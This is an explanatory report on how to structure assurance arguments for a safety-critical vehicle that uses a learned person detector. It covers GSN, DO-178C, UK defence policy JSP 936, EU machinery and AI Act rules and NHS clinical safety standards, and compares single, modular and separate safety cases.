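# Splitting the assurance argument for a safety-critical system that contains machine-learned components

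## What an assurance argument is and what a learned component changes

An assurance argument is the reasoning that links evidence to a claim about a system, such as the claim that a railway signal or an infusion pump is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument, its evidence and its assumptions form an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Regulators, customers and operators read the case to decide whether the system may enter service. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965 and say that other fields, including car-making, healthcare and high-rise building, have since adopted them. They also stress that a safety case runs from the start of development until the system is retired.

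Many safety-critical systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The rest of the system, including brakes, wiring, ordinary software and operating procedures, is the conventional part. The two parts may fall under different rules and officers and come from different suppliers, in which case a single assurance argument with a single owner can be a poor fit. Whether to split the argument depends on what an assurance argument has to do and which of its steps a learned component changes.

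### A small argument in words

The example throughout is an invented driverless vehicle that carries supplies between the buildings of a depot where people also walk and work. A front camera feeds a person detector, a neural network that engineers trained on images and whose settings stay fixed after training. When the detector reports a person ahead, the driving software slows or stops the vehicle. A conventional laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is ahead and triggers the brakes independently of the detector and the driving software. A remote supervisor watches from a control room and can stop the vehicle, but does not approve each movement beforehand.

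Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm from the use of AI. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and Habli wants the people exposed to it to have a part in judging what is acceptable. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm: in the depot, the vehicle drives on towards a person in its path. A safety requirement states what the system must do to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. Here is one, with a short argument for it:

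> The scanner and brakes stop the vehicle before it reaches a person standing in its path. The scanner detects any person at the edge of the braking zone, and from that moment the brakes stop the vehicle inside the zone. Trials with dummies support the statement about the scanner, and full-load brake tests support the statement about the brakes. The floor is dry and level.

The opening sentence is the main claim, and the next sentence contains two smaller claims that support it. The argument is the step from the smaller claims to the main one. The trial and test reports are the evidence. The remark about the floor is an assumption, a statement the author takes as true without support.

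The argument can fail in two ways. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional network, borrows a distinction from logic. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Rain on the depot floor makes the small argument unsound because it makes a premise false. Widening the claim from a person "standing in its path" to anybody at all makes the argument invalid, because someone may step out from behind a rack when the vehicle is too close to stop, and more brake testing would not fix this. Most real safety arguments are inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but leave some doubt.

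Engineers can write the wet floor into the operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed a system or component and in which they have shown it to work. The assumption then becomes a limit on use that somebody has to enforce, often the duty holder. The duty holder is the person or organisation accountable for a safety duty, and in many cases also accepts the remaining risk. According to the guidance, one system may have several duty holders because several duties can apply to it.

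Safety engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation's symbols and rules. Four of these symbols are enough for the braking argument.

| GSN element | Shape | In the braking argument |
|---|---|---|
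| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The vehicle stops before it reaches a person standing in its path |
| Strategy (how smaller goals support a larger one) | Parallelogram | Argue over the two steps of a stop: registering the person, then braking |
| Context (how to read a goal or strategy) | Rounded box | The operational design domain: depot routes with dry, level floors |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | The report of the full-load brake tests |

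Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. No goal may support itself, even indirectly through other goals. According to the standard, drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to make it true. It does let a reader see where to object.

Feakins and colleagues object to a published safety argument for an AI model because it supports the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no reasoning to connect the two. GSN allows evidence directly beneath a goal, which is fine for a claim as narrow as "the brakes stop the loaded vehicle within the zone". But a claim as broad as the cyberattack one needs an explanation of why those particular results would establish it.

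### How engineers argue for ordinary safety software

Software inside the scanner decides when to brake. Civil aviation has a long-established way of arguing for such code, set out in the standard DO-178C. The standard grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that developers at level A must link four descriptions of the software: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. They must also link the requirements to tests. For the scanner, the chain might run as follows.

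- **System requirement:** the vehicle stops before it reaches an object in its path.
- **High-level requirement:** the software commands braking whenever an object lies inside the braking zone for the current speed.
- **Low-level requirement:** at each scan, look up the length of the zone, compare it with the shortest distance reading, and switch on the brakes if the reading is shorter or missing.
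- **Source code:** the few lines that do this.
- **Tests:** readings just outside the zone, on its edge and just inside it, at each speed, and one missing reading.

Developers trace the chain down to find requirements that lack code or tests, and up to find code that no requirement calls for, such as a forgotten branch that ignores the scanner during maintenance. The standard's term for this is extraneous code, and it counts against the applicant even if it works perfectly. Developers then measure which parts of the code the tests have exercised, because an untested line may contain a function nobody asked for.

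Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that the aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. The guidelines set a numerical limit on how often hardware may fail, but for software they prescribe a level of care in development, which rises with the severity of what could go wrong. So the scanner's developers argue that they have found and corrected the errors in their code, with a confidence that rests on the rigour of the process, rather than that the code fails less than once in a given number of hours.

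### Where training breaks the chain

The top levels of the chain still apply to the person detector. The vehicle must still stop for people, and a high-level requirement might be that the detector reports every person within a given distance. But nobody can write the detailed specification that should come next, because nobody can write out which patterns of pixels make up a person in a hooded coat crouching behind a trolley. This is largely why the designers chose a learned component. In place of the detailed specification, they collect labelled images as training data, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until its answers match the labels well enough.

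Habli calls the underlying problem under-specificity, a gap between what people intend an AI function to do and the concrete specification from which engineers build it. He pairs it with opacity, the difficulty of explaining how a model arrives at its outputs. Regulators have noticed both problems. The European aviation regulator, EASA, writes that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level. Its US counterpart, the FAA, goes further in a research plan, calling low-level tracing and repeatable testing neither appropriate nor feasible for many AI technologies.

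Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined which objectives of DO-178C fail. Tracing fails because nobody can map a given weight to a given function of the network, the way a programmer can explain what a line of code is for. Code coverage remains achievable but loses its meaning, because the program that runs a neural network is a short, fixed sequence of arithmetic, and a single image picked at random can exercise every line. The weights determine the network's behaviour, so the depot would learn almost nothing from a perfect coverage score about whether the detector recognises people.

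They also found a limited solution, which is to treat the trained network as the low-level requirements. The standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect, so the approach works for functions whose failure has only minor consequences. The design of the surrounding system can put a function in that class. In Pai's main example, a camera and a neural network detect "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and warn the crew. The safety assessment rates a lost warning as minor because the pilots are looking for the signs anyway. The depot's laser scanner might similarly make a detector failure less serious, provided that the scanner is independent of the detector.

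Security evaluation faces the same difficulty. *SoK* (2026), a study of how security products fail evaluation, contrasts learned components with products whose claims an evaluator can check one entry at a time. In its account, a learned component's behaviour is a function, and people discover the component's characteristic failures rather than specify them. The paper leaves open what a requirement for a classifier should state.

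What remains is to measure how often the component is wrong, which makes the evidence largely statistical. It is easy to misread why. Zietsman attributes the breakdown of aviation's method to AI systems being non-deterministic, so that the same input may produce different outputs. That is true of many chatbots, which pick their words partly by chance. It is not true of a frozen detector. As Pai explains, a model that no longer learns gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, and if the answer is wrong it will be wrong every time. Chance enters through the images that happen to turn up. Pai writes the probability of failure as

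$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

where *f* is the trained model, *X* the set of possible inputs and *y* the correct answer for input *x*. The term **1**<sub>f</sub>(*x*) is 1 if the model gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr<sub>X</sub>(*x*) is how often *x* occurs in use. In words: add up the frequencies of all the inputs on which the model fails.

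The detector's failure probability depends on where and how it is used. If the vehicle moves to a depot where people wear dark winter coats, the probability may rise even though the detector's weights have not changed. The argument therefore depends far more on the operational design domain than it did for the scanner, and a careful description of that domain includes how often each condition occurs. Engineers cannot compute the sum because there are too many possible images, so they test the detector on images it has not seen in training and infer a bound on the failure probability, with some stated confidence. The bound is useful only if the test images resemble those the camera will capture in operation.

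The claim about the detector therefore becomes that, in these conditions, it misses people no more often than a stated rate. That rate has to come from how safe the whole vehicle must be. Pai, for example, derives a limit on missed signs from a numerical limit on a hazardous event. He limits failures caused by missed signs to 4 in 10,000 flights, then halves this to 2 in 10,000 on the assumption that an average four-hour flight meets two signs. Aviation used to set this kind of numerical limit only for hardware. Published methods such as AMLAS, from the University of York, set out how to build the supporting argument for a learned component.

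Aviation's standard for machine-learned components, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), is still a draft and may change before publication. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives the target publication date as 31 December, as of early October 2026. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a processor for avionics, describes the draft's development process as a W made of two Vs. One V covers designing and validating the model, and the other covers implementing it and verifying it on the target hardware. In Zietsman's summary, the emphasis moves from complete requirements to a complete operational design domain, from tracing code to tracing the origins of data and models, and from fixed behaviour to statistical bounds.

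All of this assumes that the weights stay fixed in use, as they do in the depot's detector. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA's current proposal excludes continuous learning from safety-related systems for now.

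### Dividing the design, the argument and the accountability

"Splitting" the assurance of such a vehicle may mean separating its parts, writing separate arguments, or making separate people answerable for the result. These are different decisions, and making one does not settle the others.

The depot vehicle's design is already divided, since the scanner can brake without the detector, but someone still has to choose where the learned component ends. Pai's sign detector passes its output to a filter, which confirms a sign only after enough detections in a run of twelve images. An earlier account of the same system placed the filter in the braking controller. Pai places it inside the learned component, arguing that it is inseparable from detection. Moving this boundary changes which component has to meet the numerical target, and so which argument has to cover the filter, even though the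 code stays the same.

Authors can divide the argument in ways like these or in different ones. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group accepts that a case may be divided by system element, potentially with different owners, as long as someone manages the relationships between the parts. One technique is to write argument modules, which are sections with a defined interface to the rest. But documenting two safeguards separately does not make them independent. A collision that knocks the front of the vehicle out of alignment can disable both the camera and the scanner, and both rely on the same brakes.

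Two people are accountable in the depot. The vehicle's safety duty holder accepts the remaining risk to those who work there, and a separate officer for AI has a say over whether the detector may go into use. This arrangement resembles the one in UK defence policy on AI. Both people could sign one argument that covers everything, or one of them could own two arguments. Nobody can leave the duty with the software. In the FAA's view, as Military Aerospace quotes it, responsibility for meeting requirements rests with the system designer and the AI developer, "not the AI itself".

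There is a serious case against dividing the argument at all. Habli treats safety as a property of the whole system in its context. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to write a separate safety case for one stage of an AI model's training, because the division obscures how the stages affect each other. The working group's condition about managing the relationships is meant to address this problem, so it matters a great deal whether anyone manages them. Suppose the detector's argument tolerates some missed people because the scanner will catch them, while the scanner's argument assumes that the detector has already slowed the vehicle enough to stop within the braking zone. Each argument reads well by itself, but together they form a loop, which GSN forbids, and a reviewer who has only one of them cannot see it.

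## Mapping who governs which part of the system

A loop like that one persists when nobody has both the authority and the documents to read the two arguments together. It therefore helps to write down who governs each part of the system before deciding how to divide the argument. A part's governance chain consists of the people and bodies that set its requirements, approve it and accept its risk. Four questions are enough to trace this chain. The table gives the answers for the depot vehicle. Both the vehicle and the posts in the table are invented.

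| Question | Conventional part (scanner, brakes, driving software, procedures) | Learned component (person detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets its requirements? | The vehicle maker's safety engineer | The safety engineer sets the tolerable rate of missed people; the AI officer sets rules for training data and monitoring |
| Who holds the evidence? | The vehicle maker | The detector's supplier, which keeps the training and test images |
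| Who accepts the remaining risk? | The safety duty holder | The safety duty holder |
| Who can order it stopped? | The safety duty holder | The safety duty holder or the AI officer |

The remote supervisor can halt a moving vehicle but has no say in whether it is then taken out of service.

Each cell in the table should name a post that somebody holds now and the source of its authority, such as a law, a company policy or a purchase contract. If the entry is "nobody", that needs fixing before anyone writes an argument.

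### What two answers in one row do to a single argument

A single argument has one owner, who vouches for all its premises. The choice is easier in the depot's third row than in the others because the same person appears there twice. That person accepts the whole risk and wants one account of it, which favours a single argument.

Requirements can conflict. The safety engineer wants the supplier to keep every image in which the detector missed someone, for investigations. The AI officer wants the supplier to delete images of depot staff after a month to protect their privacy. Both requests are reasonable, but the supplier cannot meet both, and the owner of a single assurance argument has no power to settle the conflict.

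In the evidence row, the duty holder relies on the claim that the test images resemble what the camera sees in the depot, but the supplier holds those images and treats them as a trade secret. The duty holder can accept a summary or insist that the purchase contract grant access to the images. Getting access is much easier before signing the contract than afterwards.

If the last row has two answers, an argument can suddenly become unsound. Suppose the AI officer suspends the detector because the supplier has reported a fault. The scanner and brakes still work, so the vehicles keep running. But the argument for the vehicle relied on the detector to slow it early near blind corners, where someone may step out too close for the brakes alone to prevent a collision. The officer's order has made the argument unsound, though the officer did not sign it and may never have read it.

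When a row lists a second name, the part may need only a second approval, meaning that another person or body must agree before it goes into use. A separate argument requires more, because it needs its own claim, reasoning and evidence. The distinction matters when reading a law or policy, because most of the rules below require approvals and leave the structure of the argument to the applicant.

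### UK defence: AI approval beside the safety case

The depot's AI officer has a real counterpart in UK defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets the rules for ministry staff who develop or use systems containing AI. Part 1 is the directive, and its current public version is 1.1, dated November 2024. In it, "must" marks compulsory steps and "should" good practice.

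The ministry says that existing roles in software governance "do not change simply because the software includes AI" (paragraph 96). It adds a further layer of governance because of public concern about the responsible use of AI, for example in weapons or personnel software.

That layer starts with the Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each of the ministry's Top Level Budget organisations, the large bodies that share its budget, must appoint one. The officer must ensure that every AI project in the organisation has appropriate assurance of ethical and responsible use. Every project must identify its officer, and the senior responsible owner of a medium- or high-risk project, who answers for its delivery, must also tell the officer about it. Each year the organisation's executive board must send a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary,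 one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. According to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, which summarises the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), each major organisation in the ministry has appointed its officer.

Large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, should also have an Ethics Manager and some independent check on ethics. The Ethics Manager may also hold another job, and the ministry suggests the safety or quality manager, provided that the person is competent and independent enough. One person can therefore belong to both the AI chain and the safety chain at working level, although the two chains are separate higher up.

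The level of approval a project needs depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines the impact of a risk with its likelihood.

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example by the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The Top Level Budget organisation, which may delegate the decision |

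A cheap project can therefore go to ministers even if its cost alone would not have required it. The ministry also pays special attention to AI that contributes to the use of force and to AI in novel or contentious applications. Teams must refer such projects to its central AI policy unit when the risk warrants ownership at the top of the department.

The Ministry of Defence uses "ethical" broadly. Reliability is one of its five ethical principles for AI, and physical injury is among the harms that teams must consider. If the depot belonged to the ministry, a failure to detect a person would concern both the AI chain and the safety chain.

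The rating also links the two chains. Teams should rate the risk that remains when controls are in place and working as intended, and one of the detector's controls is the laser scanner. A dependable scanner might lower the rating from major to moderate and keep the decision inside the organisation. But the evidence for the scanner is in the safety case. If the scanner later turns out worse than its tests suggested, the detector will have been approved at too low a level, and the Responsible AI Senior Officer may learn of the problem late.

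JSP 936 is less definite about who can order a stop. When an AI system presents unacceptable ethical risks, such as severe harm already occurring, development or deployment must halt safely until people can manage those risks. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be withdrawn from use until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level". JSP 936 does not name the person who gives either order, so each project has to assign that authority itself.

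Older safety standards also apply. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for whole systems, and Defence Standard 00-055 covers the safety of programmable elements, including software. According to the ministry, machine learning is the only AI technique that 00-055 currently addresses. That is enough for the depot's detector, but not for an AI planner that follows hand-written rules.

In *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, Inge, Gardner and Brooking explain that the senior responsible owner signs the safety case while a programme is acquiring a system. Once the system is in service, the duty holder or another accountable person who operates it signs the case. The three writers, two of whom work for the ministry's equipment organisation, consider it impractical to ask the operator of a warship to sign a separate case for every component, so the component cases have to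 feed into one argument for the ship.

They also describe a common way to divide the top claim. The organisation that acquires the system argues that it is "safe to operate", and the organisation that runs it, such as the Royal Navy, argues that it is "operated safely". The division is by organisation, so both claims cover every part of the system, learned or conventional. The people who write the safety case may still be unable to get the evidence. Inge and colleagues complain that in many cases consultants write it for an existing product with little information about its design or use, so it reflects neither the designer's good work nor the hazards that operators meet.

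Risk acceptance is more complicated in defence than at the depot. The duty holder accepts the safety risk, but when an AI product passes between organisations, the receiving Responsible AI Senior Officer must also accept the risk of using it. When the hazard is a missed pedestrian, both people are accepting largely the same risk.

JSP 936 requires a separate approval for the learned component but not a separate safety argument. Teams must analyse the safety risks peculiar to AI and include them in the "relevant wider safety cases". The Ministry of Defence calls its AI assurance requirements an overlay on traditional approaches and warns against duplicate processes. The law firm Burges Salmon reads the policy similarly, as an attempt to build legal and ethical compliance into AI assurance instead of running it as a separate exercise.

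The closest thing to a separate argument is a short one about whether to use AI at all. For AI components with a major or higher risk, the project should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement through the AI governance chain. For the depot, this would mean explaining why slowing early for people justifies a learned detector when a scanner can already stop the vehicle. That explanation is worth having, but it would not show that the detector is safe.

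Readers should check the version of JSP 936 before relying on these paragraph numbers. The Ministry of Defence undertook to review the document at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. When it introduced its 2025 report, the ministry still called Part 1 its principal policy framework for adopting AI. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists version 1.1 as the enacted text in its entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*.

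Part 2, the guidance, is a bigger obstacle. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a military ethics tool, lists it as the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit" and says the general public cannot currently obtain it. A supplier can therefore find out who approves a major risk, but has to ask its contact in the ministry for the full criteria that make a risk major.

### A learned person detector under EU machinery law

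If a company sold the depot vehicle in the European Union, it would fall under EU product law, which changed in July 2026. The AI Act sets rules for AI across sectors. The Machinery Regulation covers machines and their safety components, and applies from 20 January 2027. Both rely on conformity assessment, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. In some cases a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess such products, must take part.

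*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock et al., 2025) works through a case very close to the depot's, a person detector that serves as a safety component in a machine. The paper predates the 2026 change. At that time, the AI Act classed an AI safety component as high-risk if the Machinery Regulation required a third party to assess it.

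A component that keeps learning in use always needs third-party assessment. The depot's detector does not learn in use, but devices that detect people appear on a second list in the regulation. The manufacturer of such a device could do without the notified body only if there were a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that gives products meeting it a presumption of compliance. The same detector could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on whether that standard existed.

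If the detector had been classed as high-risk, the AI Act's own requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity would have applied to it, making it directly subject to two regulations.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. It moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws that apply together with the Act, to Section B, where the product law is the main source of requirements. Little of the AI Act now applies directly to a high-risk AI component in a machine. The provisions that still apply are mainly the article on classifying components as high-risk, a new article on testing in real conditions, and a block of amending and closing provisions. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy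 of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording together.

The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act and gain the same presumption of compliance.

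The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply for about eighteen months without these additions. Wolny and colleagues point out that the regulation's general principles oblige manufacturers to consider foreseeable risks, including those from embedded AI, so a manufacturer who sells the vehicle in that period still has to deal with the detector. The gap would exist even without the move to Section B, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for components of regulated products also start on 2 August 2028.

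The European Union also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if the purpose its provider intends for it is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions that solely assist the user or improve performance do not count. A supplier probably could not exclude the depot's detector by describing it as an aid to smooth driving, because the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety. Still, whoever fills in the requirements row should check what purpose the supplier has declared.

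According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a single manufacturer will not, in principle, need one assessment of the AI component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine under machinery law. So EU law does not require a separate argument for the detector, nor does it require separate approval under the AI Act if one manufacturer makes the whole vehicle. If another company sells the detector as a safety component in its own right, the detector may need its own assessment, though under the Machinery Regulation.

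EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the package, objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that the change pushes AI in machinery towards sector rules and away from the general rules of the AI Act. The Commission has to keep the level of protection consistent with the Act, so whether machinery workers lose any protection depends on the requirements the Commission writes.

A more basic difficulty is that the manufacturer can pass the assessment without writing an assurance argument. Wolny and colleagues report that safety cases are rare in machinery manufacturing, that the main machinery safety standards do not cover them, and that neither regulation contains a structured argument for why meeting its requirements makes a machine safe. They propose safety cases to fill this gap but concede that the empirical evidence for their value is weak. A depot that buys such a vehicle may therefore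 receive a declaration of conformity without the reasoning behind it. If its duty holder needs that reasoning, the purchase contract has to require it.

### The two clinical safety standards in the NHS

The National Health Service in England divides responsibility for clinical risk management between the developers of a digital health technology and the organisations that adopt it. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to adopting organisations, and each must carry out its own risk assessment.

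The developer of a tool that has learned to flag urgent chest scans can measure how often it misses an urgent one, but only the hospital can work out what happens when its radiologists read the flagged scans first and an unflagged one waits over a weekend.

An NHS organisation must not buy a technology that lacks assurance under the developers' standard, or deploy one that lacks assurance under the standard for deploying organisations. This comes closer than JSP 936 or machinery law to requiring two arguments, because the developer and the NHS organisation must each show that they have assessed and reduced their own risks. Both still have to deal with the learned component, much as a warship's acquirer and operator both have to deal with its radar. The split therefore does not separate the learned component from the rest of the system.

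A divided duty protects patients only if both halves are carried out, and often they are not. The reported figure of 25.6% for full assurance is easy to misread. It comes from *Digital Health Technology Compliance*, for which Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. They asked how many digital technologies each organisation used and whether these had assurance under the two standards. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that 204 organisations replied and 178 of them gave full or partial data, covering 14,747 deployments.

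The 25.6% is the share of its technologies that the median organisation had fully assured. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance and sixteen reported that none of their technologies had assurance. Across all deployments, Oskrochi and colleagues found a lower share, 17.4%, fully assured. Another 13.3% were assured under only one of the standards, and 70.1% had no documented assurance. (The published percentages add up to slightly more than 100.) The pooled figure is the better guide to how many deployments lack assurance, because the median gives every organisation the same weight, whatever its size.

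The missing documents are worrying for governance, even though they do not prove that a technology is unsafe. In most of these deployments, the hospital would have had nothing to enter for either owner in the evidence row of its table. The survey depends on what each organisation could find when asked, and Oskrochi and colleagues note that no public data had existed on how many such technologies the NHS uses.

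A central body could check the developer's half of the assurance argument once on behalf of all hospitals, but each hospital would still need someone responsible for the other half. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* describes a 2026 follow-up study whose researchers want to balance central assessment with local risk management, because some risks depend on how an organisation introduces a technology. The study did not cover primary care or adult social care, where compliance remains unknown.

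### A general-purpose model bought as a component

Suppose the depot later adds a language model that turns typed requests, such as "blue crates to the workshop before noon", into a list of trips. The depot buys it from a developer whose model also drafts letters and computer code for many other customers. A general-purpose model like this needs its own column in the governance table, because its developer did not build it for depots and has duties and a regulator unrelated to vehicles.

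Under the European Union's AI Act, only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Its AI Office also supervises AI systems built on such a model when the same company or corporate group makes both. The exception is systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as machinery. So even if one company made both the language model and the vehicle, the Commission would supervise the model and national authorities would supervise the vehicle under machinery law.

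The AI Act obliges the model's developer to give those who build on the model documentation about its capabilities and limitations. This documentation covers the model in general and will not include how often the model confuses the depot's workshop with its wash bay. Article 25 of the Act requires the supplier of a component for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, but that article no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission does not have to carry it over into the Machinery Regulation. The vehicle maker would have to negotiate for the same terms, possibly with a developer many times its size.

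How much this matters depends on the harm a wrong trip list can cause. If ordinary software blocks every route outside the operational design domain, a mistake delays work at the depot. Without that block, the model might send a vehicle down a wet ramp where nobody has tested the brakes. In that case the model would count as a safety component, because its failure could endanger people.

EU law thus gives the model a separate supervisor, but it does not require the developer to argue that the model is safe in a vehicle. Some developers voluntarily publish safety arguments, but these address other dangers. The one that Feakins and colleagues criticised concerns cyberattacks, so even if it were flawless, it would not support any claim about where the vehicle drives.

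The UK Ministry of Defence requires the same confidence in AI that it buys as in AI that it develops, and accepts that its teams may have to do extra assurance work where a supplier's evidence falls short. When a supplier builds on third-party software, tools or data, the ministry's teams must require the supplier to develop "compelling arguments" for why this has not undermined confidence in the result. The ministry does not ask for a separate safety case for these arguments. If the AI comes from outside the UK, the Responsible AI Senior Officer must also be satisfied that it meets UK policy, and the project needs a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance.

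Before anyone reuses an existing model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have appropriate access to information about it, including its assumptions, its known errors and the operational design domain it was designed for. A general-purpose model is likely to lack a specific domain, because its developer may have designed it for any text customers enter. The depot would then have to define a domain itself and test the model within it.

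The fourth row of the table is also different for such a model. The duty holder can disconnect it at any time. But if it runs on the developer's computers, the developer can also replace it with a newer version or withdraw it, for commercial reasons unrelated to the depot. Unless the contract requires notice, the depot may not find out until the trip lists change.

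## Choosing between one argument, linked modules and separate cases

The depot could cover the person detector inside the vehicle's own argument, give it a section with its own owner, or ask for a separate case that another body approves. Knowing who governs each part does not determine which option to use. Defence policy and machinery law mostly leave the choice open, so somebody has to make it, preferably before signing the purchase contract.

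### The three forms

A single argument has one owner, who vouches for every claim in it, from the vehicle's safety down to the detector's test results. Data scientists and brake engineers supply evidence to that owner but do not sign the argument.

Linked modules still make up one case, and one person still accepts the vehicle's risk. But sections of the case have different owners, and each owner signs for the guarantees that other sections depend on.

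Separate cases each have their own top claim and their own approver, who can refuse the case whatever happens elsewhere. A system argument joins them. In the depot, the forms would work out roughly like this:

| | Single argument | Linked modules | Separate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The duty holder signs everything | Each owner signs a module; the duty holder signs the system argument | Each body approves its own case; the duty holder signs the system argument |
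| Who sees the evidence | The duty holder can see all of it | Each owner sees the evidence for their module; the duty holder sees every module's claims and assumptions, and can ask for more | Each body sees the evidence for its own case; the duty holder may see only the approved claims |
| What a change costs | A review of the whole argument | A review of the changed module and of any other module that the change affects | A new approval for the changed case and a check of the system argument |

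Suppose the supplier retrains the detector because staff have new winter coats. In this invented example, the vehicle's argument contains 60 claims, 20 of them about the detector, and a reviewer can check ten a day. With a single argument, reviewing everything takes six days. With linked modules, the review takes two days, provided the retrained detector still misses people no more often than its module claims. Four retrainings a year would then take eight days of review instead of 24. Separate cases need the same two days of review per retraining, plus the wait for the approving body, which could easily be longer than the review.

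The owner of a single argument could also review only the 20 claims about the detector, but would first have to work out which of the other 40 depend on them. Modules save this work only if somebody wrote down the dependencies beforehand, and they save nothing if the retrained detector no longer meets the guarantee that other modules rely on.

### Reasons to split

Having two approvers justifies separate cases only when one of them must approve a self-contained case or has no right to see the rest of the system. Otherwise both can approve the same argument, so the most obvious reason to split is often a weak one.

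Different expertise is a better reason, because few safety engineers can judge a detector's test data, and data scientists seldom know the tools in which safety engineers build their arguments. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents pyAC, a framework meant to close this gap by supporting writing claims and producing evidence in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with runnable code. Its example uses pictures of traffic signs rather than a product from TRUMPF, the German machine manufacturer where three of the researchers work.

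The example concerns the quality of test data, which must be new to the model, represent the conditions of use and carry correct labels. A notebook uses a technique called confident learning to find labels that are probably wrong, and a person then checks and corrects them. The notebook also records which versions of the data and the model were used, so that an outside assessor can repeat the check. In the depot, a labeller might overlook a person behind a trolley in an image. If the detector overlooks the same person, the test counts the mistake as a correct answer.

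Jöckel and colleagues describe two ways to divide the work between safety engineers and data scientists. The safety engineers can break a claim down completely in their own tool and ask the data scientists only for evidence, which fits a single argument. Or they can hand over a broad claim about the learned component and let the data scientists break it down and return the accumulated evidence. The data scientists then control the reasoning too, so they should sign for it, which in practice makes it a module. Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate the tool but do not measure whether it leads to better arguments.

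Learned components may also change faster than the machines around them. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, observe that traditional safety standards fit poorly with machine learning's typically quick, repeated development cycles, which are often spread over several organisations. The Ministry of Defence requires risk management to keep pace with changes in AI systems (paragraph 194). If an argument takes six days to review after every retraining, it will probably fall behind the system, or the supplier will put off retraining a detector that needs it.

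Splitting can also help when a supplier will not share its evidence with the duty holder. An independent assessor could inspect the depot supplier's test images in confidence and approve a separate case for the detector. The duty holder would rely on the assessor's judgement. If the supplier will not show the evidence to anyone competent to assess it, a separate case only moves the unsupported claim into another document. The Ministry of Defence advises its teams to consider access to data and algorithms, as well as to the finished models, when they contract for AI (paragraph 203).

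The remaining reason is that some claims do not belong wholly, or at all, in a safety case. The depot may have to argue that it stores images of its staff lawfully. It may also have to argue that the detector does not miss wheelchair users more often than other people, which is a claim about fairness as well as safety. An average over everyone in the test images could hide such a difference, because few of those people use wheelchairs. A safety engineer can supply the miss rate for each group, but may not be the right person to decide what difference is fair or whether the law allows the depot to keep the images.

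### Guidance that covers only the AI aspects

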